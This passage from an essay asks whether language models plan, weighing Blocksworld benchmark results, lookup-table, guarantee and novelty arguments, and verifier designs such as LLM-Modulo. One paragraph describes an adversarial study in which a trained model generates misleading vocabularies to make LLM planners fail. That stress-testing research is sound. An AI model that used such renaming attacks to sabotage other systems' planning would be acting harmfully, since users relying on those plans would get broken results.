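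The first 15 plans contain 2,252 steps and no errors. For even a 50% chance of that, *p* would have to be about 0.9997. But with the same *p*, Gemini should have solved about 12 of the last 16 problems, and it solved none. No single value of *p* fits both halves of the results well. Gemini was more accurate than the formula predicts up to about 500 steps, and much less accurate after that.

One plausible reason for this pattern is that the steps of a plan depend on shared pieces of work. To free a block at the bottom of a tower, the model has to work out from a shuffled list of facts which blocks sit above it and in what order. Dozens of steps then follow almost mechanically, so if the model gets this wrong, many of them fail together. Another plausible reason is that a reasoning model can correct mistakes in its trace before it writes the final plan. In one example, Gemini's summarised trace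 included checking the plan against the initial state for missed blocks and typing errors.

There also seems to be a limit on effort. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and that failed attempts tended to have high token counts. Some failures were total collapses, such as a 16-step answer to a problem that needed 1,614 steps. Others had exactly the right number of steps but were invalid, because a single wrong block name could invalidate a plan. The formula describes these small errors better than it describes a collapse.

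Plan length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the same 33 problems as abstract puzzles about rearranging a graph, a network of points and arrows. Gemini solved 14 of the 33. It failed the first problem, which needed 22 steps, but solved the last, which needed 1,284.

So a measured success rate at a given problem size is a better guide to reliability than a calculation from *p*. These problems also suit a simple method, because the towers can be cleared one at a time. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini outperformed LAMA on them, but LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, so this comparison is weaker than the one in the competition study.

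### The lookup-table objection

Even a perfectly reliable system might not be planning. The philosopher Ned Block made the general version of this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Its replies could match an intelligent person's, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

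For small Blocksworld problems, someone could actually build such a machine. There are C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *n*!/*k*! ways to arrange *n* blocks in *k* stacks, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five blocks, adding up the results for one to five stacks gives

120 + 240 + 120 + 20 + 1 = 501 arrangements.

The 501 arrangements of five blocks give 501² = 251,001 problems of turning one complete arrangement into another, including the trivial ones where nothing has to move. Each solution takes at most a few lines of text, so a table of all of them would fit easily on a phone. A program that looked up its answers in this table would always be right and would need almost no computation. It would pass any test that used no more than five blocks, which includes the Blocksworld part of PlanBench.

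By the output criterion, this program plans perfectly on five-block problems. Most people would say it doesn't plan at all, and that any planning happened when someone filled in the table.

The usual reply is that the objection works only for a small range of problems. The table for ten blocks would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, more than 5,000 for every parameter in DeepSeek-R1, so a model that can solve arbitrary ten-block problems can't be using such a table.

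That argument needs a small correction, because the names of the blocks don't matter. A program could rename the blocks in a standard way, look up the renamed problem, and translate the answer back. This would shrink the ten-block table by a factor of about 3.6 million, to roughly a billion entries, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. So a program could succeed with ten blocks by using a table and renaming, but this method can't explain success with hundreds of blocks. With 477 blocks, the largest number in the competition study, the table would need more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries even after renaming, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

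Someone who judges by output can therefore reject the table without looking inside it, by requiring reliability over a large range of problems. The table fails as soon as the problems get bigger. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, takes a related position on conversation, holding that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

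Defenders who reply this way still concede quite a lot. They make range part of the criterion, so a score means little until someone specifies how many different problems the system could have faced. They also rely on tables being too big to build, but Block could imagine a table of any finite size, and a large enough one would pass any test that people could actually run. Defenders would then have to accept that such a table plans, or admit that valid plans are only evidence of planning and not planning itself. Accepting that the table plans is consistent, but I suspect few people would find it natural.

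A system that doesn't use a lookup table could still be following the standard Blocksworld recipe, which works for any number of blocks and takes at most four actions per block, so at most 1,908 actions for 477 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used this recipe.

Following the recipe counts as planning if we judge by output, and it would also count under competition scoring. But a recipe for stacking blocks doesn't help with running an elevator or painting a floor. A system that succeeds in all eight domains needs either a different recipe for each or a way to find one. Finding a workable recipe for an unfamiliar domain is much closer to what critics of the output view mean by planning.

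## The view that a planner must guarantee its results

Some planning researchers hold that a system plans only if someone can show, from the way it works, that its answers are right. They don't count valid plans for every problem tried so far as enough, because the system could still return a bad plan for the next one.

### Soundness, completeness and unsolvable problems

Soundness (returning only valid plans) is easy to achieve on its own, because a program that never returns anything never returns an invalid plan. Completeness (finding a plan whenever one exists) isn't very useful on its own. A program that prints every possible sequence of actions will print a valid plan if there is one, but the user still has to find it.

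A stricter version also requires the system to report when no plan exists. Completeness doesn't require this, since a complete system may run forever on an unsolvable problem. In classical planning, the number of states is finite, so a systematic search can in principle always determine whether a plan exists. Suppose the goal in the three-block example were A on B, B on C and C on A. A program that tries every applicable action and records each state it reaches will find 22 states and then no new ones. None of the 22 satisfies the goal, so there is no plan. But a problem with *n* facts can have up to 2ⁿ states, so searching them all may take far too long.

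Outside classical planning, no system can correctly decide for every problem whether a plan exists. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves this for problems in which an arbitrary computer program works out the result of each move. Roughly, the proof constructs a planning problem whose moves simulate the system working on that same problem, and whose goal is reachable exactly when the system declares it unreachable. If the system declared that no plan exists, it would be wrong, and any plan it offered would fail. An accurate system, meaning one that never makes a false claim, therefore has to answer "don't know". That answer makes the goal unreachable, and people who trust the system, in the sense that they take its accuracy for granted, can prove this in a few lines. So a definition of planning that required a correct verdict on every problem of this kind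 would exclude every system.

### The case for guarantees

Kambhampati and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in their 2024 position paper. They start from the fact that a plan can look reasonable to a lay reader but fail when someone carries it out, because one step undoes the conditions another needs. They mention travel guides compiled mostly from language-model output, which disappointed buyers who had expected usable plans.

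Kambhampati and colleagues then distinguish knowing a domain's actions and usual recipes from assembling them into a sequence whose steps don't interfere with each other. A system could know all four Blocksworld actions and still stack A on B too early. They found that language models guessed executable plans more often when the rules were relaxed so that actions no longer interfered. They suspect that many reported successes came from problems with little interference, or from people who did the assembling themselves by prompting the model until the plan worked.

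Finally, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system can't guarantee its plans if it can't tell valid plans from invalid ones. Their group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, and found it no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings and ended with wrong ones. The case for guarantees doesn't depend on their further claim that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way.

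These arguments support different conclusions. The travel guides are a good reason to check plans before using them, but not to deny that the unchecked system planned. The point about interference amounts to a prediction that language models will fail where steps interact, and the competition results are now strong evidence against it. Only the point about vouching would still apply to a model that got nearly everything right.

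### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati and colleagues' remedy is LLM-Modulo, a design in which the language model proposes plans and other programs accept or reject them.

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a candidate plan.
2. A translator, which may itself be a language model, puts the candidate into the form that each critic can read.
3. The critics examine it. Hard critics test correctness, and for PDDL problems the verifier VAL can do this. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and language models can fill that role.
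4. If every hard critic accepts the candidate, the system returns it and stops.
5. Otherwise, the critics send back feedback. This may be a bare "try again", one error, a list of all the errors, or a suggested repair.
6. A controller combines the feedback into a new prompt, sometimes varying it to draw out a different kind of plan, and the model proposes again.

The soundness comes entirely from the hard critics. Even if the model proposes nonsense, the system won't return an invalid plan. Completeness depends on the model, because the critics can't accept a valid plan unless the model proposes it. In early tests with feedback from VAL, the design solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. On obfuscated Blocksworld it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed plausible plans.

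The guarantee also depends on how accurately the world is described. VAL checks a plan against a PDDL file. If the file for a living room leaves out the couch, a plan for dragging the coffee table can pass the check and still end in a collision. Kambhampati and colleagues want language models to help write these descriptions and human experts to correct them, so the system's soundness in practice depends partly on how careful the experts are.

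### The o1 study

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on 600 small Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8% of them, while the best earlier model had solved 62.6%. On 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

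They also made 100 of the small problems unsolvable by adding a fact to the goal. The model recognised 27 of these as unsolvable and returned an empty plan for 19. For the other 54, it wrote out a full plan that could not work. When random strings replaced the names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and began to declare solvable ones impossible, doing so for 11.5% of them.

On the standard problems, o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem and cost about $42 per hundred. Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in an average of 0.12 seconds each, at almost no cost.

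Valmeekam and colleagues then ran o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in a loop with a verifier on the test sets below. The loop ran for up to ten rounds, or up to 15 for o1-mini on graph colouring. The costs are totals for each test set.

| Test set | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% ($52) | 98.2% ($139) | 0.9% ($16) | 10% ($41) |
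| Sokoban | 12.7% ($43) | 43.6% ($203) | 10.9% ($5) | 12.7% ($17) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% ($27) | 94% ($56) | 50% ($3) | 84% ($14) |

The verifier's feedback probably helped o1-preview find better plans, though Valmeekam and colleagues could not see how the model used it. On the longer Blocksworld problems, o1-preview solved 98.2% after seven rounds of feedback. Eight attempts without feedback, with an average success rate of 23.6% each, would have solved at most 88%.

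These scores are now out of date. By 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was solving Blocksworld problems that needed hundreds of steps. But Valmeekam and colleagues mainly objected that o1 gave no guarantee of correctness, and higher scores don't provide one.

### Later models on unsolvable problems

Recent models are much better at identifying impossible tasks. In *BANGLAPLAN*, Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) wrote 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, 256 of which have no solution. They made the impossible ones by changing a single detail. In one problem, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing an exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel for 25 minutes. The student can arrive in time if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30.

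| System | Impossible problems recognised | Solvable problems wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% |
| Always answering "impossible" | 100% | 100% |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one of the 256, even on a low reasoning setting. The last column matters as much as the first, because a system can recognise more impossible problems just by saying "impossible" more often. Without reasoning, Qwen often did this. By contrast, the older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts, but missed most of the unsolvable ones.

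Masud and colleagues' problems involve schedules, routes and allocations rather than classical planning, and many of their conflicts can be found by adding up times or quantities. Proving that no sequence of actions reaches a goal can be far harder. But the unsolvable problems given to o1-preview didn't need a long proof either. Blocks can be rearranged into any consistent set of stacks, so the extra fact must have made the goal contradict itself. So the improvement since 2024 looks real, but these results don't show how well the newest models would recognise a classical problem that is unsolvable for a less obvious reason.

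Models also detect some kinds of impossibility less reliably than others. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the models generally handled explicit contradictions far better than missing information. GPT-5 did best on unsolvable tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the testers removed a required tool. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Models that check their own plans

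Later evidence counts against the claim that language models can't check plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro propose a plan, check it, and try again if it found a fault, up to ten times. They prompted the model to check each plan as a verifier does, by testing each action's preconditions and writing out the resulting state.

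On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model voted five times on each plan. A perfect checker in the same loop would have given 91.5%. The improvement depended on detailed instructions. On a set with up to seven blocks, a single check per plan with those instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%, but a prompt that only asked the model to reason about whether the plan was valid left it at 57.5%. On obfuscated problems, self-checking raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%.

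Self-criticism does not always help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave agents a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. With the critic, impossible actions ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it, and many more attempts ran out of turns. The critic's input was only the history of the attempt. It had no instruction like Bohnet and colleagues' to write out every state, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

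Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, so their figures probably understate what current models can do. But a model can be a very good checker without being sound. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the model had accepted, and a sound checker never accepts an invalid plan.

### Accepted planning programs that lack guarantees

If only guaranteed methods counted as planning, some of the field's best-known programs might not qualify. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, the most successful automatic planner at the 2000 competition. FF estimates how far a state is from the goal by ignoring all delete effects and counting the actions in a plan for this easier problem. In the three-block example, FF estimates five actions instead of six because it ignores the need to put C down before the hand can pick up anything else.

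FF's first stage is a form of hill-climbing. From the current state, it searches outwards for the nearest state with a lower estimate, adds the actions that lead there to its plan, and repeats. It never takes an action back. If it reaches a dead end, a state from which no plan can reach the goal, it fails even though a plan existed at the start. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner creates a dead end. Blocksworld has no dead ends, because the hand can undo every move.

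Hoffmann and Nebel proved that FF's hill-climbing stage always succeeds on problems without dead ends. But working out whether a problem has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. FF therefore runs the hill-climbing stage without checking, and if that fails, it starts again with a slower search that is complete.

A defender of guarantees can fairly say that FF as a whole is complete. But when its incomplete first stage succeeds, FF would produce the same plan without the second stage. It would be strange to say that FF starts planning only when the first stage has failed.

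LPG departs further from systematic search. At the third International Planning Competition, it solved more problems than any other fully automatic program. Gerevini, Saetti and Serina (2011), in *Planning Through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG*, explain that it works on a draft plan with faults, such as an action whose precondition nothing has made true. It repairs one fault at a time, with some randomness in its choices, until none remain and the plan is valid. But local search keeps no record that would let it rule out every alternative. When it stops without finding a plan, it has usually reached a limit, which doesn't show that no plan exists.

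Completeness also assumes unlimited time and memory. In the competition study, even the strongest planning program left about a third of the tasks unsolved. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compares Fast Downward with GPT-5.2 on 48 problems in each of two domains, chosen to strain conventional programs. With five minutes per problem, Fast Downward solved 27.1% of the Blocksworld problems and 14.6% of the Grippers problems, in which robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, in an average of about 102 seconds. Fast Downward offers many search methods that differ greatly in speed, so another setting might have done much better. But a completeness guarantee doesn't help someone who needs a plan in five minutes if the program is still running by then.

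### A random generator with a verifier

The opposite test is to find something that has a guarantee but doesn't seem to plan. Imagine a program that attempts the three-block example by choosing at random among the actions that are applicable at each step, and stops after six. There are 2 applicable actions at the start, then 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 along the correct route. Only one six-step plan works, so the program finds it with probability

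1 / (2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2) = 1/216.

On its own, this program almost always fails. Suppose, though, that a verifier rejects every failed attempt and lets the program try again. The combined system is sound, since it can only return a valid plan. It has about a 99% chance of success within 1,000 tries, and with unlimited tries it is almost certain to succeed. If the program also picks the length of each attempt at random, unlimited tries make it almost certain to solve any solvable planning problem. The whole system takes a few lines of code, and the part that proposes actions does not use the goal.

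The combined system isn't useful on larger problems. With three choices per step, a particular 20-step plan would turn up about once in 3.5 billion tries. Valmeekam and colleagues make the same point about a generator of random strings, which may eventually be right but is useless in practice. The combined system also can't establish that a problem is unsolvable, because however many plans have failed, one it hasn't tried might work.

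The example shows that we can learn very little about the generator from a guarantee. The o1 results show this with real systems. On the longer Blocksworld problems, o1-preview and o1-mini both worked with sound verifiers, so neither combination could return an invalid plan. But the combination with o1-preview solved 98.2% of the problems and the one with o1-mini solved 10%, a difference that soundness doesn't measure.

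### Guarantees and reliance

Defenders of the criterion can reasonably reply that the guarantee belongs to the whole system, and that they never said the generator in such a system plans. In LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati and colleagues describe the language model as guessing. Defenders can say that the random program counts as a planner, though a terrible one, only when it is combined with its verifier.

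This is consistent, but it moves the argument away from language models. If the requirement applies to the whole system, a language model combined with VAL meets the soundness requirement. Corrêa and colleagues counted only plans that VAL accepted, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in their study is what such a system would have achieved with one attempt per task. The combination isn't complete, but neither is FF's hill-climbing stage. If the fact that the verifier provides the guarantee means that the language model doesn't plan, then by the same reasoning, attaching a verifier to a person would make the pair a planner without showing that the person can plan.

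The criterion conflates two questions that seem better kept separate: whether something is a planner and whether one should rely on it. Guarantees bear mainly on the second. Engineers who learn that a bug makes a planning program occasionally return an invalid plan would stop trusting it and fix it, but few would conclude that it had never planned.

How reliable a planner must be depends on how serious its mistakes would be. Someone arranging a meeting can accept a system that is right 98% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues are right to ask for more where an invalid plan could do irreversible harm. They also mention network security, where the useful answer may be that attackers have no workable plan. A model that recognises 99.6% of impossible problems can provide evidence for that answer but can't guarantee it.

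Even there, the guarantee doesn't have to come from the system that found the answer. As Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note, a program can prove that a problem is unsolvable and issue a certificate of the proof. Another program can then check the certificate, much as VAL checks a plan, so no one has to trust the program that produced it.

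## The view that planning shows only on unfamiliar problems

A correct plan for a familiar problem may be weak evidence of planning, because the system could have recalled the plan or combined parts of plans for similar problems. Some researchers therefore hold that only unfamiliar problems can show whether a system plans.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, where he describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds an answer word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The model can therefore blend several imperfectly retained sources into an answer that appears in none of them. If that is right, a plan's absence from the training text isn't enough to show that the model worked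 it out.

Kambhampati compares testing language models to asking the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates who heard it had to think. Now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions. Language models are trained on much of the web, so their good answers may also reflect earlier exposure to similar questions.

The weaker part of his case rests on how the models are made. He argues that nothing about learning to predict text would lead anyone to expect principled reasoning. But a program that worked out a plan and then printed it would also produce each word in light of the words before it, so calling something a next-word predictor doesn't explain how it arrives at its predictions. Developers also now train reasoning models on whether their final answers are correct, which wasn't true of the models he was writing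 about.

The point about evidence is more convincing. A tester can't tell from a right answer whether a system recalled it or worked it out, so the test needs problems on which recall would fail and planning would still succeed.

Kambhampati adds that finding a shortcut doesn't count as reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar problem

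A problem can be new in several ways, and success means something different in each case.

| What is new | Example | What success would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | A five-block problem missing from the training text | Recall of that exact answer | Adapting a similar answer, or following a recipe |
| The size | 200 blocks, when the published examples have five | Reuse of complete answers to small problems | Following a recipe that works at any size |
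| The names | Blocksworld with "attack" in place of "pick up" | Reliance on what the names usually mean | Recognising Blocksworld from its structure |
| The domain | Hospital beds, with rules written for the test | Recall of a recipe for that domain | Borrowing recipes from similar domains |

Problems that look new often closely resemble old ones. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their plans, then tested it on 600 others with three to five blocks. If we ignore the blocks' colours, there are only 2,368 different problems of turning one complete arrangement of three to five blocks into another. The goals in the experiment covered only some of the blocks, so the exact count differs, but many of the test problems may well have matched a training problem in everything except the colours. GPT-3 still solved only 122 of the 600 (20%), compared with 6 before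 fine-tuning. Kambhampati worried that fine-tuning would turn planning into retrieval, but in this experiment GPT-3 did poorly even at retrieval.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Kambhampati's group renamed the actions and facts in Blocksworld to make retrieval harder without changing the problem. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "on the table" becomes "planet" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". The action "attack B" requires, among other things, the facts "planet B" and "harmony". A second version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. Drew McDermott had used the same method in the 1998 planning competition to check that the programs worked on any domain.

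Planning programs pass the renaming test easily because they never use the meaning of a name. To test whether pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, a program only checks that every label in pre(*a*) also appears in *s*. If the renaming is consistent, every valid plan for the original problem corresponds to a valid plan of the same length for the renamed one.

GPT-4 did not pass when Valmeekam and colleagues, who also built PlanBench, gave it 600 problems in several formats. The table shows how many it solved.

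| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | not tested |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not tested |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | not tested |

GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems with an English prompt and one example. It solved 9% of the renamed versions when the example tracked the state after each action, and at most 4.3% with the other prompts. GPT-3.5 labeled most of the renamed problems unsolvable.

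Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success the models had probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names in a problem should not affect reasoning. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-4. But the same test now counts in favour of the best models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the competition tasks when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string.

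A sceptic can reply that Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on renamed problems, much as candidates learned about manhole covers. That could explain good scores on Mystery Blocksworld itself, but it is less convincing for success on new tasks in eight domains, with new strings for every name. If practice on renamed problems had taught a model to handle arbitrary names, the model would also have gained the ability the test was meant to measure.

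### What renaming tests

Renaming removes helpful meaning and can add misleading meaning. Experiments from late 2026 separate these effects, but they used models that are no longer the strongest.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the action and fact names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of them. The shortest plans were the same length at every stage, so the problems had not become harder. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. With only 40 problems the small differences mean little, but the overall decline suggests that the names had been helping the model, though it still solved more than half as many problems without them.

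Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the names that most hurt a model's planning. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it when another model failed to plan with them and when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. A conventional solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. The table gives success rates when the planning model had one attempt and no outside help. Two of the tasks take place on a small grid, where an agent has to reach an object or find a key and unlock a door.

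| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names from the untrained attacker | Names from the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Reach an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
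| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

These are worst cases by design, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would fail with names that weren't chosen to make it fail. Still, reaching an object is a very easy task, and it is odd for a capable planner to fail at it because of the vocabulary.

In a more informative follow-up experiment, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each strange name ordinarily meant. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and it planned well when the task was rewritten with its own translations. So the model could interpret the rules and order the actions separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once with misleading names.

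This makes failure on a renamed problem hard to interpret. Suppose a driver agrees that "left" will mean right and "right" will mean left. The driver will probably take some wrong turns, but nobody would conclude that they can't plan a route. Changing the story in a planning puzzle can also double the time people need to solve it. If planning required robustness to names, people would only partly meet that requirement.

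Success on a renamed domain is also hard to interpret, because a model may recognise the domain from its structure and use what it already knows about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done this in four of the eight competition domains. It also solved only a few fewer tasks in the other four after they were renamed, which is better evidence of planning.

### Larger problems and new domains

Bohnet and colleagues made the problems larger by adding blocks to the goal tower, each of which started in a different tower. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. When they posed the same problems as graph puzzles, the model failed occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150.

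At that size, recalling whole plans doesn't explain Gemini's success well, but following a recipe for clearing the towers one after another does. Bohnet and colleagues also tried putting two goal blocks in each tower, which makes clearing one block depend on the other. Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but its valid plans were now typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It seems to have had an efficient method for the simple arrangement and a cruder one for the harder arrangement. Bohnet and colleagues think Gemini was simulating the changing state of the blocks, but they couldn't rule out that it was repeatedly applying a pattern.

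New domains should be a harder test, though the evidence from older models is unclear. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two new domains, one that assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity and one that moves patients between hospital beds that may be dirty or blocked. These were not systematically harder for the models than Blocksworld and two other classic domains. The shortest plans in the new domains had 2 to 11 actions, while those in Logistics had up to 63, so the shorter plans may have made up for the unfamiliar rules.

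*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) generates a new system of rules for every question. Each is a Petri net, in which "places" hold tokens and "transitions" use up tokens in some places and add them to others, much as actions delete and add facts. One type of question asks for the smallest number of transitions that will put enough tokens in a target place, which is in effect the length of a shortest plan. Other types ask, for example, whether the net can ever get stuck. Averaged over all the types, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% on the easy level, 91% on the medium level and 78% on the hard level, where guessing would give about 25%.

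Petri nets date from 1962 and have a large literature, so the models' training data certainly covered the formalism, but it can't have included the individual nets. The gain from extra computation is also hard to explain by simple recall. On the hard level, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31% with medium reasoning effort and 78% with the highest setting. Looking up a stored answer shouldn't take that much longer on the hard questions.

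ARC-AGI-3 goes further by giving players hand-made games without instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as progress. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

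The scores from March did not show that the models couldn't plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that players also have to explore, infer rules from sparse feedback, test hypotheses and recover from wrong assumptions. A failure at any of these could ruin a game. Memory can also affect scores, and much of the difference between Astra's two scores probably comes from what the model could remember. Success is stronger evidence about planning, because a player has to plan as well as manage everything else to win. It would be hard to argue in late 2026 that the best models succeed only on problems they have seen before.

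### Recalled cases and recalled methods

AI researchers have long built planning programs that depend on retrieval, although the approximate-retrieval argument treats retrieval and planning as alternatives. In case-based planning, a program looks up an old plan for a similar problem and adapts it. The best-known example is CHEF, a program Kristian Hammond described in 1986 that creates stir-fry recipes. Asked for beef with broccoli, CHEF starts from a recipe for beef with green beans and swaps the vegetable. Its simulation predicts that the broccoli will go soggy in the liquid from the beef, so it changes the recipe to fry the beef and broccoli separately and stores the corrected version. Kambhampati himself worked on this kind of planning, and in 1992 he and James Hendler published a theory of how to modify and reuse plans.

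Valmeekam and colleagues loosely compare a language model to the retrieval half of such a program. They gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, the planning program that repairs faulty drafts. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from nothing and 20.1 from a random plan of the same length. GPT-4's drafts helped even though most were wrong. On Mystery Blocksworld they did not help, and LPG needed 16.1 steps.

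This suggests a better complaint, which is that GPT-4 usually failed to adapt what it remembered so that the actions fitted together. Starting from something remembered was not the fault, since CHEF does that too. A model that produces valid plans for problems with hundreds of blocks must somehow be adapting its first idea correctly, wherever that idea came from.

A system can also retrieve a method instead of a plan. Generalised planning is the search for one program that solves every problem in a domain. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses the example of Spanner, a domain where a man walks between locations, picks up spanners and tightens loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. In the usual layout he can't walk back, so a good strategy for any number of spanners is to pick up every one on the way and then tighten the nuts at the end.

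Finding that strategy looks like planning for the whole domain at once, while carrying it out on one more problem looks more like following instructions. Language models can find some of these strategies. *GenePlan* (2026) has a model write a Python function that is meant to return a plan with as few actions as possible for any problem in a domain. Two of its eight test domains, called trading and research, were invented so that the tests would include domains the model hadn't seen in training. According to *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, programs written by language models have solved every test problem in 14 domains, although this doesn't prove that they solve every problem in those domains.

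A model that recognises Blocksworld and decides to put every block on the table may be recalling a method that someone else found, but it still has to apply that method to these particular blocks. Whether this counts as planning seems to depend on how much work the method leaves to the solver. A stored six-action answer leaves none. With "Clear the towers, then build from the bottom up", the solver still has to work out which blocks are on top of which and list every action in order. "Compare the current state with the goal and reduce the difference" leaves nearly all the work to the solver, and people learn this method from others too.

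Kambhampati's exception suggests testing whether a system understands a method it has recalled by changing a rule so that the method no longer works. For example, if the table has room for only three stacks, a system can't begin by spreading ten blocks across it. A system that can check the recalled method against the rules will notice this and do something else, whereas one that applies the method automatically will attempt something impossible. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) builds such tests by adding constraints to problems from Blocksworld and another domain, CoinCollector. These tests are arguably better than renaming, because the words stay clear and only the familiar solution stops working.

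### Novelty as evidence

If planning required a novel problem, whether a system was planning would depend on its past as well as on what it was doing. LAMA keeps nothing from one run to the next, so if it is given the same problem twice, it goes through the same computation twice. It would be absurd to say that it planned only the first time. A job candidate might also have heard the manhole question years ago, forgotten the answer and worked it out again. The interviewer can't tell this candidate from one who memorised the answer, even though the other candidate only recalled it.

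Novelty is better understood as a way to tell whether a system works plans out or only recalls them. Suppose both kinds of system would solve 95% of a set of familiar problems. A success on one of these problems is equally likely from either kind, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Now suppose that on unfamiliar problems, a system that works plans out would solve 60% and one that only recalls them would solve 5%. A success is then 12 times as likely from the system that works plans out.

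Failures on the same unfamiliar problems are weaker evidence than successes. The system that works plans out fails 40% of the time and the one that recalls them fails 95% of the time, so a failure favours recall by a factor of only about 2.4. If confusing names raise the first system's failure rate to 90%, a failure provides almost no evidence either way. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. This is why GPT-4's failures on Mystery Blocksworld were weaker evidence than they seemed at the time, and why the recent successes in unrecognised domains are fairly strong evidence against simple recall.

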